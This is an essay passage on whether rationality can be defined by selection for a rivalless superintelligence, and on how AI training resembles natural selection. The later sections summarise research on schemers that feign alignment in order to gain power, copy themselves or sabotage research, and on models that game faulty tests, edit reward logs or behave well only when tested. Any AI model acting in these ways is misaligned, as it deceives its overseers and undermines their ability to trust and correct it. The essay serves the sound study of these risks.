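On the present-tense reading, an agent is rational if selection is favouring it now, and irrational if selection is favouring others over it. The singleton has no competitors, so selection can do neither. It is therefore neither rational nor irrational, just as someone running alone is neither winning nor losing. Ebtekar asked whether defining rationality would still be meaningful in a world with such an agent, and on this reading the answer is no.

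A defender could accept that answer, but it has the odd consequence that an agent could escape all criticism of its choices by destroying everyone who chose better. Suppose the singleton had one last rival, smaller but growing faster, and destroyed it. Before then, the singleton's circular preferences made it irrational because they were helping the rival to catch up. Afterwards it had the same preferences and wasted just as much, but it was no longer irrational.

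The singleton also still has decisions to make. It might have two ways to track asteroids that use the same resources, but one misses 10% of asteroids and the other misses 0.1%. On the present-tense reading, picking the worse method would not be a mistake, even if the singleton wanted very much to survive.

### The historical reading

On the historical reading, we judge the singleton by what selection favoured while selection still acted. If the singleton descends from agents that competed for resources, and the wasteful ones died out, its circular preferences are a defect, like a leaking heart valve.

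A historical standard of rationality resembles Ruth Millikan's view that an organ's function depends on how such organs succeeded in the past. Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) points out that a diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, which is why we call the heart defective. A theory based only on what the heart can do now could not explain this. A historical standard of rationality would similarly allow agents to fall short of it, and would still apply after selection had stopped.

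Millikan also argues that we need history to know which conditions to judge an animal in. She imagines Amos, a mouse who tends to run away from cats, though not when he is underwater or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. We therefore have to describe his tendencies under "normal conditions". These can't be the average conditions for mice, because if someone tossed every other mouse into outer space, Amos's main tendency under normal conditions would be to explode. They can't be the best conditions for his survival either, since those would include no cats. Millikan concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which the tendencies of mice actually helped them survive.

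The best-known difficulty for historical accounts is Swampman, a thought experiment the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987, in which particles collide by accident and form an atom-for-atom duplicate of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, not even Davidson's closest friends could tell the difference, but Swampman's heart and eyes have no functions on a historical account, because he has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this result and writes that such a creature "falls under no norms".

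On the historical reading, the singleton would be irrational but an accidental duplicate of it would not, although both would waste the same resources for the same reason. An accidental duplicate of an excellent planner would not be rational either.

Millikan also assigns functions to the products of things that have functions, so a superintelligence that engineers designed from scratch would have functions, unlike Swampman. A can opener that works on a new principle is still for opening cans. But the superintelligence's functions would depend on its makers' purposes. If they had built it to convert its resources in circles, perhaps as a spectacle, its preferences would be working properly.

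Millikan answers the Swampman objection by arguing that imaginary cases cannot refute a definition of this kind, just as fool's gold does not refute the chemists' definition of gold. Nothing as complex as a person has ever appeared without a history of selection, so our intuitions about such a thing may be unreliable. The philosopher Fred Dretske supported this reply with another example, in which a storm in a junkyard happens to produce a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't move. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, though we may still want to say that it is broken.

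This may be a good defence of a theory of functions, but it is less convincing for a theory of choice. If Swampman is hungry and pours away his only soup, he will stay hungry, whether or not he had ancestors. One could reply that without a history he has no desires, and so cannot fail to satisfy them, but many people find that even harder to believe. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* describes Swampman as by far the scariest threat to historical theories of what thoughts are about, and reports that some philosophers have responded with versions that don't depend on history.

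Even if an agent has a long history, it is not obvious why an old environment should set the standard for its choices now. Suppose the singleton's ancestors competed to settle new star systems, and rivals claimed a tenth of the remaining systems every year. Probes launched after one year of testing worked 90 per cent of the time, and probes launched after ten years worked 99.9 per cent of the time. Ancestors who launched after one year settled 81 per cent of the systems, and those who waited ten years settled only 35 per cent, so selection favoured haste. On the historical reading, waiting would still be a defect in the singleton, even though it now has no rivals and can settle 99.9 per cent of the systems by waiting but only 90 per cent by hurrying.

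A defender could say that selection really favoured settling as many systems as possible, which now requires patience. Philosophers face a similar problem with frogs, which catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. A frog's visual system helped its ancestors by detecting such things and by getting them food, and the frog's history may not determine which is the system's function. If the successful ancestors' behaviour fits both "launch early" and "settle as many systems as possible", their history doesn't determine which standard the singleton inherits.

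Some philosophers base functions only on recent selection, so that a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. But the longer the singleton remains free of selection, the less recent selection there is to base functions on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal that traits that have stopped varying keep their functions as long as they are still useful. "Useful" here presumably means that a variant without the trait would do worse if there were one, in which case the standard no longer depends only on history.

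### The counterfactual reading

On the counterfactual reading, we ask how the singleton would fare if selection acted on it. The propensity theory of fitness supports this approach. If an organism's fitness were just the number of offspring it happened to have, its fitness could not explain why it had many. Pence and Ramsey describe how Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, solved this problem by treating an organism's fitness as its propensity to have different numbers of offspring with different probabilities.

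A disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A lump of sugar that nobody puts in water is still soluble. Likewise, a singleton that never meets a rival may be disposed to lose to one, so we could call it irrational even after it has escaped selection.

But whether something dissolves depends on the liquid. Gold dissolves in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid but not in water. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity interpretation and relates fitness to a particular environment, population and number of generations. Biologists can usually find these out by studying the organism. The singleton has no competing population, so anyone assigning it a fitness has to invent one.

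Suppose the singleton converts its resources to another use once a year, its imaginary rival keeps to one use, and the two are otherwise alike. After ten years, the singleton will have about 90 per cent as much as the rival, so selection disfavours its circular preferences. If a blight then halved the resources of any agent that had kept to one use for ten years, the singleton would have about 90 units for every 50 that the rival had, and selection would favour circular preferences. The singleton would also end up with more than its rival, even without the blight, if the rival converted everything twice a year. All these results reflect real dispositions of the singleton, but they imply opposite conclusions about whether it is rational.

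We can narrow the choice of rivals. In *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*, Elliott Sober points out that traits which always occur together must have the same fitness, even if one promotes survival and the other is harmful. In a population of one, all traits occur together, so the singleton's circular preferences are exactly as fit as its brilliant engineering. To isolate the effect of the preferences, we have to compare the singleton with a variant that has the same engineering but different preferences. This rules out the rival that converts everything twice a year, but the environment could still contain the blight.

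It also matters whether the singleton would behave differently if it had a rival. Suppose it goes round in circles only while it is alone, and would stop as soon as a rival appeared. It would then do as well in any contest as a variant that never went round in circles. Under the counterfactual reading, only its performance against a rival matters, so this behaviour would not be a fault, even though the singleton is actually alone and would still be wasting 1 per cent of its resources every year.

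A defender of the definition could instead imagine thousands of isolated singletons, each leaving copies in proportion to the resources it has after a century. Selection would then disfavour those that waste resources. But the defender would have chosen a contest that rewards agents for keeping resources, and could have judged the wasteful ones irrational just by pointing to the waste.

### Judging the agent by its own aims

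We can criticise the singleton without referring to selection. After 99 conversions, it is using its resources for telescopes again, as it was at the start, but it has only 0.99<sup>99</sup>, or about 37 per cent, of those resources left. If it prefers more telescopes to fewer, it prefers its original position, which it could have kept by doing nothing. It has therefore failed by its own standards, and so has an accidental duplicate that does the same thing.

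The singleton ends up with fewer telescopes and gets nothing for the ones it lost, even though it preferred the result of every conversion to what it had before. With circular preferences, it will want something else whatever it does, but losing telescopes for nothing is worse than that. It could limit the damage by never choosing an option worse than one it has given up, a policy that Elliott Thornley suggested for agents with gaps in their preferences. It would convert its telescopes into libraries, then refuse to convert the libraries into gardens, because it likes gardens less than telescopes. It would still prefer gardens to libraries, but it would keep 99 per cent of its resources.

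This criticism fails if the singleton does not value what it spends. It may enjoy the changes themselves, just as a tourist who wants a round trip can rationally pay for it and come home with less money. Yet on the counterfactual reading, the singleton would still be irrational if its imaginary rivals competed for resources and didn't spend them on such changes. This gives the singleton no reason to stop, since the rivals don't exist and it prefers the changes to the resources.

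Alternatively, the singleton may care how it uses its resources but not how much it has. The waste will not matter to it for a long time, but even a small telescope needs some material. If it starts with 10<sup>40</sup> kilograms and converts everything once a year, it will have less than one kilogram after 9,165 years. If it wants telescopes, gardens or libraries after that, it has a reason to save resources now, but otherwise the waste does not deprive it of anything it wants.

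The singleton's preferences might still be open to one criticism. If it had to choose one of the three uses permanently, it would prefer another to whichever it chose, so it could not decide on the basis of its preferences. Preferences are supposed to guide choice, so this is a defect even when it does the singleton no harm. It is less clear that picking one anyway would be irrational.

Judging agents by their own aims does not settle the disputes that led Ebtekar to turn to selection. A singleton with consistent preferences could still wonder whether to make triangles for a distant agent in the hope that it would return the favour. Causal and evidential decision theorists could agree about what the singleton wants and still disagree about whether making triangles is a good way to get it. Selection could help settle the dispute only if someone specified an imaginary contest, and the choice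 of contest might determine the answer.

### Whether advanced agents become rational

An agent powerful enough to escape selection may be unlikely to have circular preferences. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2019) uses that term for the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. He takes the idea seriously but suspects that a strong version of it is wrong.

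Krueger's main example is a program that learns to classify things from labelled examples. Suppose it classifies pictures so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would get a tenth of them wrong. A program that would do anything for a perfect score could replace the test with pictures that all belonged to one class. In Krueger's experience, typical classification programs became more accurate without replacing the test, even when they had the opportunity.

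Krueger suggests that self-improvement may have limits. If you keep adding one to a number, you will pass every finite number but never reach an infinite one. Similarly, an imperfect agent might keep improving and yet never adopt a fundamentally different way of reasoning. He thinks random changes and evolution-like pressures might push AIs past limits that they would not cross by improving themselves. If so, a singleton that escaped selection too early might keep some of its flaws for ever.

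One commenter on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* thinks agents will tend to remove their flaws when they design their successors. The commenter imagines an agent that is perfectly rational except that it can never doubt that 51 is prime. The agent has no reason to build this certainty into its successor, because it expects any intelligent successor to work out that 51 is prime. The successor will then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. Our singleton might lose its circular preferences similarly. If it valued its resources and foresaw losing 63 per cent of them over 100 conversions, it would have a reason to build a successor that kept to one use. But the commenter concedes that all the examples involve agents with a single flaw, and that less orderly minds might not correct themselves this way.

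Another commenter expects some flaws to last. In the commenter's example, an agent that cares only about the next hour will build a successor that cares only about the first hour after its creation. Long after that hour has passed, the successor may control the universe and be using all its resources to pursue time travel and to address the possibility that its clock is wrong.

Krueger and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed when such short-sightedness is irrational. Shah meant an agent that cares about the next five seconds and, two seconds later, cares only about the remaining three. He considered its preferences strange but not irrational. Krueger meant an agent that always cares about the next five seconds. After two seconds, it cares about two more seconds that it ignored before, so it may regret its earlier choices. Shah agreed that this agent seemed less rational. They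 drew this distinction without asking which agent would win a contest.

The 2026 essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* argues that a superintelligence would have incoherent preferences, but that these need not lead it to choose dominated strategies. It starts from the view of some Google DeepMind researchers that a superintelligence should be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that observers find new but can learn from. The essay argues that a superintelligence must pursue enquiries without knowing what they will lead to if it is to make discoveries. It could then rank the same enquiry first, fourth or tenth, depending on what it finds.

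In the essay's example, a scientist is deciding whether to search for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, to peaceful contact, or to a Nobel Prize and nothing else. The scientist ranks these outcomes far apart and has no reason to think one is more likely than another. The essay counts choosing to search for its own sake as incoherent but not dominated. It adds that being the first to discover something can protect the scientist from exploitation by people who know more.

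Expected utility theory can handle a plan whose outcomes vary widely. Suppose an invasion has a utility of −1,000 and a probability of 1 per cent, peaceful contact has a utility of 500 and a probability of 9 per cent, and the prize alone has a utility of 10 and a probability of 90 per cent. The expected utility of the search is then −10 + 45 + 9 = 44, so the search has a single place in the scientist's order of preference. The essay argues that at the limits of knowledge such probabilities are arbitrary, and that even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. But if the scientist cannot compare the search with a safer project for this reason, the scientist's preferences are incomplete but not cyclic. If the scientist values searching for its own sake, a utility function can give searching a high value.

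The essay's more convincing argument is that no real agent can work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Even a superintelligence therefore could not rank all its possible enquiries by their consequences. The essay grants that an agent can rely on good data and be approximately right in ordinary situations. A superintelligence could then be close to a standard rational agent when repairing its factories, but much further from one when deciding what to investigate next.

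## How AI training selects behaviour

Even if a superintelligence had no rivals, someone would have trained it or the systems that designed it. Ebtekar asked whether this training could fill the role of selection. Developers now train AI systems in several stages, some of which resemble selection much more than others.

### What varies, what decides and what lasts

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a document, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), developers train models to predict text because accurate prediction requires other abilities. For example, a model has to know the rules of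 chess to continue the record of a chess game.

Pretraining is not much like selection. The text supplies the right answer and the algorithm calculates how to adjust the model towards it, so pretraining doesn't involve trying several answers and keeping the one that works.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. The model produces answers, and each receives a reward, perhaps for passing a test or pleasing a judge. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and only the two correct answers earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The algorithm then makes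 the model more likely to give answers like the two correct ones and less likely to give answers like the rest. If all eight were correct, the model would learn nothing from the problem, because an answer has to do better than its rivals to be favoured, as in natural selection.

Developers then test the trained versions, discard some, change how they train others, and release the ones they prefer.

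| Stage | What varies | What decides | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probabilities of possible next words | The word that comes next | Changes to the parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers to the same prompt | The reward | Changes to the parameters |
| Choice among versions | Trained models and training methods | Developers' tests, judgement and commercial interests | The released model and the methods behind it |

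### The replicator equation and policy gradients

The resemblance between reinforcement learning and natural selection is partly mathematical. Biologists describe selection in a large population with the replicator equation. If option *i* has share *w*<sub>i</sub> and reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, and *R* is the average reward, the share changes at the rate

d*w*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *w*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *R*).

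Options with above-average rewards spread, and the others decline. The shares can be fractions of a population or the probabilities with which a single learner picks each option. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a biologist reads the equation as describing differences in reproduction, while a reinforcement learning researcher reads it as describing what certain learning rules do when their steps are very small. A learner that takes larger steps multiplies each probability by e<sup>*hr*</sup>, where *h* is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the formula for the green and brown beetles, with e<sup>*hr*</sup> in place of the number of offspring.

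AI systems usually store a number *y*<sub>i</sub>, called a logit, for each option, and make the option's probability *w*<sub>i</sub> proportional to e<sup>*y*<sub>i</sub></sup>. Policy gradient methods move the logits in the direction that raises the average reward *R* fastest, which depends on how one measures the size of a move. The ordinary policy gradient measures it by the change in the logits and moves each logit at the rate *w*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *R*), where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the option's reward. The natural policy gradient measures it by the change in the probabilities and moves each logit at the rate *r*<sub>i</sub>.

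Each option's share, *w*<sub>i</sub>, then grows at a rate of *w*<sub>i</sub> times the difference between its logit's rate of change and the average rate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) shows that for the natural policy gradient this is exactly the replicator equation. The ordinary policy gradient follows a different rule because each logit's rate of change already includes a factor of *w*<sub>i</sub>.

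Suppose one option has a share of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and another has a share of 0.9 and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.1, so under the replicator equation the first option's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. The ordinary policy gradient changes the first option's logit at a rate of 0.09 and the second's at −0.09. The average of these rates, weighted by the shares, is −0.072, so the first option's share grows at only 0.1 × (0.09 + 0.072), or about 0.016.

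The difference matters most when a good option is rare. With the same rewards and learning rate, an option that starts at 1 per cent reaches 50 per cent after about 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under the ordinary policy gradient. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the times are about 7 and 506.

This makes the ordinary method slow to adapt when the best choice changes. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) considered a player who wins by matching an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a player using the ordinary policy gradient hardly ever shows tails, so it is slow to start. When Hennes and colleagues added a third option that always lost, this player's shortfall, compared with the best fixed choice, grew in proportion to the length of the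 game, while the shortfall of a player using the replicator rule stayed constant. They proposed changing one line of the standard algorithm to remove the extra multiplication.

The ordinary policy gradient also favours options that are already common. Suppose a model chooses two equally good options 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and a worse one the other 70. By the time the worse option has fallen to 10 per cent, the good ones will have reached about 75 and 15 per cent. The replicator equation would preserve their ratio and give them 60 and 30. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient always widens such gaps between the best options. The behaviour it selects therefore depends on the model's earlier behaviour as well as on the rewards.

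Current training methods can follow either pattern. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO as "pure selection" when the rewards contain no errors, though its equation for the method includes the extra multiplication. Adding a penalty at each step for moving far from the current policy removes the extra multiplication, and the method then follows the replicator equation when the steps are small.

### Traits that spread with the rewarded behaviour

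Under the replicator equation, the average of any fixed trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward. This is the Price equation without copying errors. A trait can therefore spread even if the reward never depends on it, as long as it tends to occur with something the reward does depend on.

Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model on 1,500 sample replies by two invented characters, Alice and Bob, to multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. Alice answered the questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The model learned to reply as each of them about half the time. The experimenters then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A.

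When rewarded only on questions labelled A, the model soon replied as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B, although the two sets were identical apart from the label. Rewarding it only on questions labelled B made it reply as Bob instead. The reward never depended on the characters' names or on refusing the other set of questions, but the model acquired those traits along with the ability that was rewarded.

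This model behaved much as if it contained separate policies with adjustable shares, although in a real model the same parameters produce all the answers. The experimenters found the same pattern in a model 27 times as large, and with characters who reasoned in English and Chinese instead of giving their names. The experiment shows that training can select a whole package of behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the experimenters had built the two characters into the model.

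### Differences from evolution

Natural selection acts on a population, but a training run usually has only one current set of parameters. In that case there is no selection between whole models, just as there is none between agents when only one superintelligence exists. Training can be described as selection only if the things being selected are the model's possible answers or dispositions.

Variation also works differently in evolution and reinforcement learning. A mutation arises without regard to what the animal needs, and nothing traces the animal's later success back to each of its genes. In reinforcement learning, the answers vary partly by chance, but the algorithm calculates how each parameter affected their probabilities and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) compare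 methods that follow a gradient towards an objective to Lamarck's theory of evolution. Darwin's theory needs only random variation and the survival of some variants.

Evolution also has no objective. According to Hamidi and Deacon, its only test is whether an organism survives long enough to reproduce, and organisms with very different abilities can all pass. Engineers, by contrast, choose what an AI system's reward measures. They could reward a model for solving equations, flattering its users or refusing every request, and training would favour whichever behaviour they rewarded. It is a separate question whether maximising such a reward makes an agent rational.

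The researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution and AI training differ so much that evolution is almost no evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to people who expect AI systems to become much more capable all at once, as humans did when they developed culture, while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. Pope points out that an animal's brain makes perhaps a billion adjustments in its lifetime, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Evolution makes only one small change to the genes before the next generation starts learning again. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they had learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

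AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result. Evolution discards each learner after billions of steps of learning and keeps only a slight change to its design. AI training therefore lacks the bottleneck that made human progress so sudden. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, which is no reason to expect other companies' cars to explode. He still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply, for instance if AI systems did much of the research, but he sees no reason to expect it to follow the human pattern.

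He makes a similar objection to treating people's indifference to genetic fitness as a warning about AI. Each person learns from birth in their own surroundings, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are more like two separate training runs than one system that evolution trained in the Stone Age and then released into cities.

This is a good reason not to predict an AI's goals from the case of contraception. It does not affect the replicator equation, which follows from the learning rule itself and describes how probabilities change within a single run. It also does not show that training will instil the goals developers intend. Pope expects that rewarding a behaviour will mainly encourage similar behaviour in similar situations. But in the model that answered as Alice or Bob, rewarding correct answers made correct answers less likely on identical questions with a different label.

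### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety at Redwood Research, try to predict what kinds of motives training will select. They describe an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that affect what it does. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish it sees. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it.

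The model's central principle is that a pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being selected. If the robot receives a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever patterns made it reach for the rubbish. The principle also applies to motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris define as patterns that favour actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. That result could be as large as gaining power or as small as closing every bracket in a piece of code.

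Suppose an AI has to write a program that passes ten tests, one of which mistakenly expects a wrong answer. A program that does what the user wants passes nine. A program that recognises the faulty test and gives the answer it expects passes all ten and earns a higher reward. Wanting to help the user is therefore not the fittest motive in this case. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that would earn the highest possible reward:

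- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that directly causes it, such as reward. A fitness-seeker satisfies the faulty test because that raises its score.
- Schemers want something that selection would help them to get later. A schemer that wants to fill the world with paperclips satisfies the faulty test so that developers will release it and give it more power.
- Mixtures of motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "kludges", combine many narrower aims that together produce the rewarded behaviour. The AI might want to write tidy code, please the user and pass every test it sees, without caring about reward or the distant future.

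All three produce the same program in training, but they could behave very differently afterwards. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to be rewarded, which makes it somewhat easier to control. A schemer would look for ways to gain power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A mixture's behaviour would depend on what it combined, and might stay close to what developers saw in training.

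The fitness of a motive can also depend on the AI's abilities. Suppose an AI wants to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If it can edit the file directly, it will do that and gain nothing from training. If it cannot, it will have to pass the tests, and will do as well as an AI that wants the reward itself.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that schemers are not always maximally fit. A schemer might give up some reward to copy itself to another computer or to sabotage research, and it might mistake a trap for a real opportunity. An AI with a mixture of narrow motives may have none that fits a new kind of task, and training will then strengthen general motives that do. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough.

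### Starting points and developers' tests

Several motives can be equally fit, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider which ones training is likely to reach. They call these considerations priors and compare selection to Bayesian updating, a comparison that is exact under the replicator equation. If the rewards stay constant, an option's share after time *t* is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e<sup>*r*<sub>i</sub>*t*</sup>. The starting share therefore acts as a prior probability and the reward as evidence, which has more effect the longer training runs. Suppose a motive starts with one thousandth of the influence and earns 0.1 more reward than the alternative. It will have about 2 per cent of the influence after 30 units of training and about 96 per cent after 100.

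Training cannot reward a behaviour that the model never tries. Many models probably finish training without finding tricks that would have raised their scores, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

Other considerations favour different motives. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than dozens of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many possible long-term goals, and any of them could make an AI a schemer. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know how readily neural networks learn each one. Speed favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because a fitness-seeker can pursue reward without first working out how reward serves a long-term goal. Narrow habits may be faster still. A schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward might also lose its original goal through disuse.

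Developers then apply a different kind of selection. They might test an AI by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants only reward will accept and reveal itself, whereas a schemer that wants to be released will refuse. Suppose that out of 100 trained versions, 60 seek reward, 30 have the intended motives and 10 are schemers. If tests eliminate 54 reward-seekers and one schemer, 45 versions remain. Two thirds of these have the intended motives, but the share of schemers has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

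If developers keep adjusting their training until a model passes their tests, they may produce one that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools for examining a model's internal computations might be harder to fool, because the model has less control over those computations than over its behaviour.

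Mallen developed these ideas in several posts in 2026. *Fitness-Seekers*, in January, broadened the usual concern about AIs that want reward to include AIs with similar motives, and *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, in May, covered their dangers and possible remedies. Also in May, he wrote that the original model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of AI motives. An AI that thought about its own motives could decide to suppress one that training had strengthened, or extend another to situations that no reward had covered. He also expects AIs to pass ideas to one another, and compares this to how culture shapes much of human motivation.

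This omission limits how well the model applies to a superintelligence, which would presumably reflect a great deal. The original post warned that the model may be useless once advanced AIs deliberately design their successors. The model is better suited to systems whose motives come mainly from rewards and tests.

### Selecting a character

Anthropic's persona selection model puts much more weight on pretraining. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who has learned to write many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. On this view, rewarding an answer also changes the model's estimate of what sort of character would give it.

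This could explain some surprising experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being decent and 1 per cent to it being malicious. Suppose also that a decent character would slip a security flaw into someone's code one time in 1,000, and a malicious one half the time. After one such example, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to about 83 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps as a teaching example, both characters would probably have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed near 1 per cent. In the experiments, models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code did not become broadly malicious.

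The behavioral selection model explains the second result differently. When the instructions ask for the behaviour that earns the reward, an AI that wants to follow instructions loses no reward by doing so, so training doesn't select against that motive. The two explanations are compatible, because the persona selection model can be seen as a detailed theory of the prior. Their predictions differ when the reward is the same but the behaviour suggests a different character. The behavioral selection model then predicts a change only if some other motive would earn more reward or was more likely to begin with.

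Marks and colleagues found other signs that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the model's training is unlikely to have rewarded it. In another company's model, a pattern of internal activity that controlled malicious behaviour also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

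They are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the AI would solve a probability puzzle, and if tails, it would help to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant, yet it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 similar messages, the version that had only been pretrained usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances, so later training had evidently affected more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

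Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that belong to no character. However, they had not noticed their model becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. If their model is right, what training selects depends heavily on which characters people have written about.

### Competition and domestication

The companies that train AI compete with one another, and some writers expect this competition to matter more than any single reward. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection, because there are many of them, they differ, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. As Boudry and Friederich report his argument, companies and governments will hand more decisions to AI to beat their rivals, and will adopt whichever agents are most effective. He expects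 those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality, because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, organisms inherit their traits from one or two parents, change in small steps, and succeed or fail without anyone planning the result. AI companies borrow methods from one another, redesign their systems from scratch, and deliberately choose what to keep.

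A better comparison, they suggest, is domestication, in which people control which animals breed. Dog breeders have often favoured gentleness and obedience, and may prevent an aggressive dog from breeding. But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so whether domestication makes an animal safe depends on what the breeders want. Similarly, commercial competition can make products safer if customers and regulators insist on safety, as happened with air travel.

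However, breeders can select only for traits they notice, and an AI that understood the selection criteria might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. If natural selection were the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers ever managing to stop it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that. But under the behavioral selection model, a schemer could arise within one training run, because scheming is one way to earn a high reward. Boudry and Friederich's reply therefore counts against Hendrycks's argument from natural selection, but it gives much less reason to think that developers will get the motives they want.

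They agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems escaped human control and began to copy themselves and compete for computing power, they would be like domestic animals gone feral, and selection could favour those best at surviving. Even so, highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small-scale experiments with language models that copy themselves and pass on variations. A much larger model wrote the code that serves as their "genome". The models met two of the conditions for natural selection, inheritance and variation, but the experiments had not yet shown that selection could improve them. Because the simplest model already copied itself too well to improve much, the experimenters built a deliberately poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

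## How rational trained AI systems are

Training with reward makes an AI system better at whatever earns the reward, but it does not necessarily make the system rational in the decision theorist's sense of maximising expected utility. To do that, an agent must know the likely results of its acts, rank those results consistently, and choose accordingly. Researchers have looked for all three in trained systems and have found good knowledge of consequences more reliably than consistent values.

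### What a capable agent must know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could simply react to what it senses. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was built or trained. This is a selection theorem in Wentworth's sense, because it derives part of an agent's structure from how well the agent performs.

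The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. The probability that an action leads to a given state is fixed and depends only on the action and the current state, which the agent can always see. The agent receives a goal with up to *n* steps, such as going to a workshop and then fetching a tool, or chooses between several such goals. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

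The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. For example, suppose a lever opens a gate 30 per cent of the time. The agent can aim for the gate to open at most *k* times in ten pulls or more than *k* times, and its first action shows which goal it chose. If *k* is 2, the best agent aims for more than 2, which happens 62 per cent of the time. If *k* is 3, it aims for at most 3, which happens 65 per cent of the time. From this switch alone, an observer can work out that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pulls would narrow the range.

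In general, if the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

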